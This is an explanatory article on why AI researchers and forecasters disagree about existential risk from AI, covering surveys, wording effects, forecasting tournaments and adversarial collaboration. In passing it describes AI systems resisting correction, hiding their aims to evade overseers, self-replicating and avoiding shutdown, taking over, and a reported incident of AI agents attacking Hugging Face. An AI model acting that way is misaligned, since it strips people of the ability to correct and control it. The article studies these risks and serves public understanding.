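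That month, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he also named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. In November he said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four. He and Brockman still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI says pausing the training and testing of its most capable models that September came at a "real competitive cost".

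## What surveys of AI experts measure, and why they seem to conflict

Hinton's 10 to 20% and Huang's zero are individual opinions, so people on both sides also cite surveys of AI researchers. Those who fear a catastrophe say that the typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 5 or 10%. That figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that asked researchers how likely a catastrophe is. Those who want attention for present harms reply that only 3% of researchers worry about extinction. That figure comes from a team at University College London (UCL), which asked researchers what worries them most.

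### How likely is a catastrophe?

Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts survey four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, she and her colleagues tried to reach everyone who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They wrote to about 20,000 people and paid respondents, typically $50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. A total of 2,778 people answered in October 2023, a response rate of about 15%.

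For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question to see whether the wording changed the answers. In three versions, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A separate question covered the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything.

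| What respondents estimated | Who got the question | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | About half | 5% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | About a quarter | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Everyone | 5% |

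A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less, not that they agreed on 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least 10%. Some gave far higher numbers, which raised the mean for the first version to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares these researchers with an audience at Harvard.

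A headline like Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* omits the spread of the answers and half of the question, which also covered futures where people survive but have no say over what happens to them. Someone who expected such a future would also have given a high number. AI Impacts admits that it cannot tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. It has some reason to think the share is low, because several respondents wrote in about other outcomes.

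AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the project's own previous round was much larger.

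The median answer to the general version was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers' fear grew less in a year than the median suggests. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median can jump like this because people answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and 49 say 10%. The median is 5%. If two of them switch from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although hardly anyone has changed their mind. The 2024 result is just past that point, with 51% of respondents at 10% or above.

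### How much the wording matters

In the 2023 survey, the group asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Perhaps the mention of control brought a specific story to mind, and people find a danger more believable when they can picture how it would happen. The jump between round numbers probably also exaggerates the gap. AI Impacts calls its finding robust because every version of the question produced a median of 5% or 10%. That is fair if the finding is that researchers do not consider the risk negligible, but the difference between the two numbers should not be given much weight.

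Forecasts of when AI will overtake people depend even more on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers could not explain the 69-year gap. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, and Portfolio reports that the gap is still unexplained. People arguing about mass unemployment can therefore cite either date from the same survey.

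The forecasts even depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Some named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others were given fixed years and estimated the probability for each, and their answers reached 50% at 34 years.

The largest wording effect comes from a different study, by Karger and colleagues in 2023, which Grace discusses in the *FAQ*. They told one group how rare some other misfortunes are, for instance that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, and then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that this result has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that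 researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. These are decent replies, but a direct test would be better. AI Impacts already randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its survey, so it could give one group the lightning example.

Some researchers don't ask for probabilities. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on language technology, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder. Respondents could also consider a catastrophe plausible whether they put its probability at 1% or 40%, so the result is weak evidence of how large they thought the risk was.

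### Who answered, and who paid

Several AI researchers criticised the 2023 AI Impacts survey in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots, noted that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where many of the people who study present harms publish. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective, since some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

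Dietterich's complaint about the assumption does not apply to the three versions of the extinction question, which mention only future AI advances or systems. But his refusal raises a more general problem, because if sceptics decline and worried people accept, the results will exaggerate the worry. With a response rate of 10 or 15%, the effect could be large. Suppose that in 2024, researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to answer as their colleagues. If *p* is their true share among everyone invited, their share among the respondents is 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*), which equals the reported 51% when *p* is about 26%.

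Grace has some evidence that the bias was much weaker than that. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end of the survey, so few left in protest when extinction came up. The median answer was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which limits how many of them can have been AI safety specialists.

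This check answers the objection about sampling quite well, but it strengthens another of Dietterich's objections. He told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, expertise in AI may not add much to the estimate. Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on this by having participants justify their estimates to each other. Grace herself says the survey answers are rough guesses. She defends them on the grounds that people used to claim nobody working on AI was worried, and the guesses show that this was false.

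The critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with available resources and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find, so she doesn't need to please anyone, and that much of it is used to pay respondents in order to reduce bias. Her answer makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but it doesn't address the subtler worry that people who already care about extinction choose to ask about it.

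But the UCL researchers also express opinions in their paper. They say that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones, and they dismiss the AI Impacts survey as "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". Their survey was part of a project publicly funded by UK Research and Innovation, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's record of the full report.

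### What worries researchers most?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wanted to know what researchers would bring up if nobody suggested extinction to them. They collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI categories of an online archive since 2020. This group was wider than the one AI Impacts had approached, and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people, offering no payment, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys.

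The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers it analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. AI Impacts points to this low rate and to the apparent exclusion of 20% of the completed surveys. The exclusions have an innocent explanation, since the team kept only surveys whose respondents had also ticked a consent box. The low rate is a weakness, and the UCL team, unlike AI Impacts, doesn't report any comparison between the people who replied and those who did not.

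The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was open-ended, and 3,718 respondents answered it. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and sorted them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced the list to 51 and coded all the answers by hand. Each answer could fall into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%.

Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk received 3.4%, or about 126 answers. Even the most common answer came from only about one researcher in ten, so the same survey would support the headline that just 7% of AI researchers worry most about jobs.

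The team also counted several closely related worries separately: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer in the last category concerned the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. AI Impacts would have grouped that outcome with extinction if it were permanent and severe.

These five codes cover between 4% of all answers, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 12%, if no answer had more than one. Nobody can calculate the exact figure from the published table. A figure near 12% is more likely, because the four codes for harmful or careless use overlapped little. Those four add up to 26.8%, and the team says that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. But some of the 12% would be very vague answers, such as one that just called AGI "the most interesting one".

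On any of these counts, most researchers named something else, but they may still be concerned. Karanam, the survey's main coder, answers "Our survey suggests not" in the title of her article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In the article, however, she writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. A question about the one thing that worries people most can't show what else, if anything, worries them.

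### How both headlines can be true

Suppose 100 researchers each think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Each also thinks that fraud, surveillance or lost jobs are certain or already happening, and names one of those as their main worry. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would report that nobody is most worried about extinction. If three researchers changed their main worry to extinction but kept the same probabilities, the UCL figure would rise to 3% and the median would stay at 5%.

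Conversely, all 100 might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and still name it as their main worry because nothing else would be as bad. A reporter could then write that AI researchers fear extinction above everything else, and an opponent could write that they give it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The two surveys agree where AI Impacts asked something closer to the UCL question. In the 2024 round, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios for the next 30 years deserved. According to Portfolio, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer, 46%, were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, even though people quote the same researchers' 10% median as a warning about extinction. The 46% is still far higher than the UCL survey's 3%, because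 AI Impacts let respondents express concern about as many scenarios as they liked.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar mixture among 272 international experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far short of human extinction. The experts ranked both false information and dangerous capabilities among the five most severe risks.

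One real disagreement remains over whether to take the 5% literally. Someone who does can multiply it by a world population of about 8 billion and get 400 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any other worry on the UCL list. On that reasoning, the 100 imaginary researchers have their priorities wrong. Someone who regards the 5% as a guess, made in a few seconds by people who had no way of checking it, will see no reason to do this calculation. More surveys of the same kind won't settle who is right.

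### Choosing the respondents

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
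| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and shows the answers people gave before the event. They chose a range instead of typing a number, so the median is a range.

AI also advanced considerably between 2023 and 2026, so not all of the difference comes from who was asked. But people usually join the field of AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, and people who think it's a fantasy seldom attend talks about it. The safety leaders may be right, since they have studied the question longer than most, but their average doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general.

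Even in this group, a risk rated highly probable was not automatically a priority. When the organisers asked where the field should direct more effort, 73% of the leaders chose the danger of *people* using AI to seize power. They leaned very slightly towards less effort on the risk of AI systems themselves taking over.

Interviews select people even more strongly than surveys do. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published videos of 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and that those with something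 to say were the most likely to agree to take part.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make AGI look closer than it is.

### What each survey can support

The AI Impacts results are good evidence that more than a few eccentrics take the risk of extinction seriously. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), supports the same conclusion, with 77% of participants agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But figures of 5 or 10% don't measure the danger, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

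The UCL results are good evidence that most AI researchers worry more about other things than extinction, and that politicians who hear only about extinction are missing much of what researchers would tell them. But the results give no reason to think that extinction is unlikely, or that the other 97% have ruled it out.

Neither survey shows that researchers support a pause. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, though 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In the UCL survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. People who hold that view can still fear a disaster. In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes from machines that surpass people were more likely than bad ones, but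 almost half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Both large surveys are also old. Researchers answered them in 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies publish less than they used to. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most of them nevertheless expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

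## Why argument rarely brings the two sides together

Surveys of beliefs about AI risk don't show whether those beliefs would survive a long conversation with someone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has twice tested whether the two sides disagree because they haven't properly heard each other's best arguments. In 2022 it held a large tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other. In 2023 it had 22 people with strongly opposed views work through the question together for two months. By the end of the second project, the two sides could explain each other's arguments well, but their typical estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

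### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead, such as elections and wars. The experts studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity.

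Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with members of their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason both to argue well and to listen.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between the two groups over four months.

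The two groups disagreed eightfold about the likelihood of extinction, but they were much closer on what AI would do in the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

Critics doubted that the tournament had fairly tested whether argument could change minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never seriously encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that they had too little time to absorb it in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. Others complained that discussion had dwindled and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

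### Eight weeks with the other side

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues set out to answer these criticisms in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate a question together, show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

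The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's long series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each summarised the other's position, and together they looked for a crux, a question whose answer would change their view of the larger dispute. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

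Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive usually would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
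| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% was mostly not due to argument. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned anything like a lesson from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five estimates went up and four went down.

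Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well either. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and people's lists for the opposing side closely resembled their opponents' own lists. Most participants were also satisfied with the other group, although a few still felt misunderstood.

The study is good evidence about these 22 people, but Rosenberg and colleagues picked them because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through a four-month tournament without being won over. Someone who had never thought about the question, or who wavered around 3%, might be easier to persuade. The outcome is at least typical of adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), which draws on scholars from various fields who had completed such projects, found that the projects usually ended with a deeper understanding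 of the problem and no clear winner.

### Would sceptics worry more if they knew more?

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that ignorance matters more than the institute's experiment implies. Field found that the experts formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people direct and can switch off, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent that might pursue its own aims and resist correction.

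Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that Russell illustrated with his coffee robot. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Field concluded that this gap in "safety literacy" appears to significantly influence how experts judge the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts this more strongly, citing the survey as showing that disagreement comes partly from differences in exposure to the main safety arguments.

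The survey can't show that, because Field measured familiarity and concern at the same time. Ignorance may keep concern low, but a researcher who is already alarmed by a new chatbot may go looking for articles about AI risk and learn the vocabulary there. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried for reasons unconnected with the literature, and that reading it changes nobody's mind. Half of the worried researchers read up on the subject and come across instrumental convergence, and so do 110 of the 800 who are not worried. Then 210 of the 1,000 know the term, the same 21% as in the survey. Of those who know it, 48% are worried, compared with 13% of those who don't.

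A third possibility is that people pick up a group's vocabulary and its worries from colleagues at the same time, as a student does after joining an AI safety group.

The numbers are also small, since 21% of 111 is about 23 people.

The institute's second project came close to testing whether people worry more once they know the arguments better. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and by the end they could explain instrumental convergence to the people who believed in it, but their median estimate of the risk moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance doesn't easily explain LeCun's view either, since he argued about instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019 and still puts the risk near zero. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject were at most slightly more worried than the rest.

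Hearing the arguments could still affect people who have never met them. Most of the institute's sceptics were professional-grade forecasters, not AI researchers, and they had heard much of the case in 2022. A trial could test the effect by giving a random half of Field's experts who were unfamiliar with the arguments a fair account of them and the best objections, then questioning both halves again some months later. Until someone runs such a trial, familiarity looks like a partial explanation of the disagreement at most.

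### How the same evidence can widen the gap

Two reasonable people can see the same evidence, agree on what it means, and end up further apart. Suppose one person starts with a 20% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe and another starts with 0.1%. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first person's probability rises to 50% and the second's to about 0.4%, so the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 50.

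Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, each of them should multiply their *odds* by four. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which become 4 to 4, or 50%. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, which become 4 to 999, or about 0.4%. Both have responded equally to the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 50, so to an onlooker the first person seems to have panicked and the second seems to have missed the evidence.

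If further evidence of the same strength keeps arriving, and each piece is independent of the others, they do eventually meet:

| Pieces of evidence | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% | 49.6 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6% | 78.4 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 6.0% | 88.1 |
| 4 | 98.5% | 20.4% | 78.1 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 50.6% | 49.0 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 19.5 |

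The second person needs four alarming pieces of evidence to become as convinced as the first person was at the start. By then, the first person is almost certain and has probably lost patience.

Reassuring evidence has the opposite effect. If both people see evidence that is four times as likely when the danger is *not* real, the first person falls to 5.9% and the second to 0.025%, and the gap shrinks to under six points. A run of quiet years would therefore make the dispute look milder, while a run of alarming years would make it look worse long before the two sides agreed.

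Real disputes are harder to resolve than the one in the example, which assumes that both people agree on how strong the evidence is. The example also doesn't explain why anyone would start at 20% or at 0.1%.

### Which past cases count

Rosenberg and colleagues think argument rarely brings the two sides together largely because they compare advanced AI to different past events. Forecasters call such a set of events a reference class. The sceptics tended to think of earlier technologies, which took decades to spread and seldom had the dramatic effects people predicted. One mentioned Y2K, the computer bug that many feared would cause chaos on 1 January 2000. The concerned group thought of what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, where many of the large mammals then died out.

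The choice greatly affects the estimate. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without dying out. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened in *n* trials at 1/(*n* + 2). That gives 1 in 3,002 per century, or about 0.03%, which is fairly close to the sceptics' 0.1%. But none of those centuries contained a machine cleverer than people, so a concerned forecaster would say that they are not evidence about the risk from one.

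The comparison with mammals has its own faults. Elephants and lions still exist, and mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them, whereas people will at least get to decide what kind of AI they build.

The groups also built their forecasts in opposite directions, as a concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi pointed out. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out: somebody builds a superintelligence, it has harmful aims, nobody stops it, and so on. If there are five such steps and each has a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of these and each is 95% likely, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% risk, so both groups' figures can come from correct arithmetic.

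Neither calculation is reliable, because the probability of each later step depends on the earlier ones. An AI clever enough to hide its aims is also more likely to get past the people trying to stop it, so the later steps in the sceptics' list are more likely once the earlier ones have happened. The same is true of the other list, since a company careful enough to pass the first test would probably do better at the second.

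The evidence that these habits of thought drive the disagreement is suggestive. Three sceptics named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the other side, and the theme ran through the forum discussions. But Rosenberg and colleagues present this part of the study as observations rather than measurements. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reasonably objected that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments on every subject, which would make this a real difference in outlook, or only about AI, in which case its members may be making a special exception for an idea they are attached to. The researchers did not ask them about other subjects, so the study cannot settle which explanation is right.

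### Who has to prove what

Nobody has assigned the burden of proof in the dispute over AI, so there is no rule for which side wins when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal court, the prosecution has that burden, so the accused is acquitted if the jury is left with reasonable doubt.

Both groups accepted the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics found it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that people would keep surviving beside something much smarter than themselves.

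The belief that survival is the default can be hard to argue with because people often hold it without saying so. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that machine-learning researchers with this attitude assume a good outcome without detailed reasons to expect one, and see no need to change anything until there is overwhelming evidence against that assumption.

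A small sign of this appears in the institute's second project. The concerned group began its own list of arguments with the point that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptics. Another reader of the institute's summary noticed that this point is missing from the list the sceptics wrote on the concerned group's behalf, though they reproduced nearly everything else, including the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to race.

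Readers then argued over who should bear the burden of proof. One pointed out that sceptics can appeal to the record, since nobody has ever built AGI and no technology has ever killed everyone. Anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain how it would happen, so the concerned group might favour theory because of its position rather than its temperament.

Another reader agreed but thought this was no excuse. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader argued, and if one fails to persuade a group of clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader also suspected bias, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

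This is persuasive as advice about what to believe but much less so as advice about what to do. When an engineer wants to open a bridge, the burden of proof is on the engineer, not on the drivers who will use it. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise puts the burden on AI companies. Andreessen puts it on those who would delay AI, asking them to justify the deaths that delay might cause. Neither view depends on a precise probability, so more precise estimates are unlikely to change either one.

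Some of the institute's sceptics were fairly close to their opponents on this point. One wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk. Another said that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. With 8 billion people alive, the 1% chance means 48 million expected deaths. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of the AI dispute into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Judging by these two sceptics, people can disagree widely about the facts and still agree on the moral question of how much risk is too much. No study has yet measured how much of the dispute comes from disagreement over the burden of proof, though it would be easy to ask people who they think should bear it.

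### This century or this millennium

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

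The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought robotics would progress slowly and some important tasks would still need people, as self-driving cars had shown. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years: human extinction, a halving of the population, or misery so severe that people rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

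| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%, which is surprisingly close. Of the explanations for the disagreement, different time horizons have the most direct support, because the difference appears in the participants' own estimates.

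But the agreement is a bit weaker than it looks. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, which can happen because the median person may differ from one question to the next. A general drop in happiness is also a very different outcome from extinction. On the narrower question of whether AI would *intentionally* wipe out humanity by 2100, the two groups' medians were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. Forecasters also have no track record for predictions as distant as the year 3023.

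Later forecasts by a different group also fit the view that people disagree less about the arrival of AGI than about what happens afterwards. In June 2026 the institute published the latest results from its standing panel on AI progress. The panel's definition required AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022 superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction, yet here they expected AGI slightly sooner. The comparison is loose because the panellists are not the same people as in the earlier studies.

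Time horizons matter for policy even if the thousand-year totals are similar. Someone can reasonably leave the problem to people who will know more about it if they expect the danger in the 23rd century, but not if they expect it before 2045.

### The missing early test

If one side expects disaster before 2100 and the other doesn't, events in the next few years ought to support one of them. The institute's second project was largely a search for such events. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which would happen before the end of 2030 if they happened at all. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and what they would think about the risk of disaster before 2100 if it happened.

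The question that would do most to bring pairs of opponents together was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

Even this question would close very little of the gap. The researchers' typical pair was a sceptic called Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so they would be about 30 percentage points apart instead of 23. If METR doesn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them about 19 points apart. Averaged over both results, weighted by how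 likely the two of them think each is, the gap would shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%. That would be mostly because concerned people would lower their estimates if METR didn't find the abilities.

Several favourite topics of public debate turned out to be useless for this purpose. Six questions would not have changed the estimate of the median person in either group at all:

- whether the American economy grows by an average of 4% a year until 2030
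- whether AI alone writes several successful apps and published academic reviews
- whether the government requires tests of AI systems before release
- whether AI becomes a partisan issue
- whether researchers publish at least four demonstrations of instrumental convergence
- whether scientists in other fields come to accept the idea of instrumental convergence

The published demonstrations are a surprising item on that list, since sceptics kept asking for real examples instead of theory. But people on both sides thought such papers would be easy to produce and would prove little. Actual harm or a real loss of control would impress the sceptics. If AI killed people in two separate events, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%.

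In some cases the participants disagreed about whether a result would raise or lower the risk. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median estimate was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. Such a sharp split would make the question a good test of the two views if the participants agreed on what the growth implied, but ten of the 22 said it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it made no difference. Such growth might mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it well enough to put it to work.

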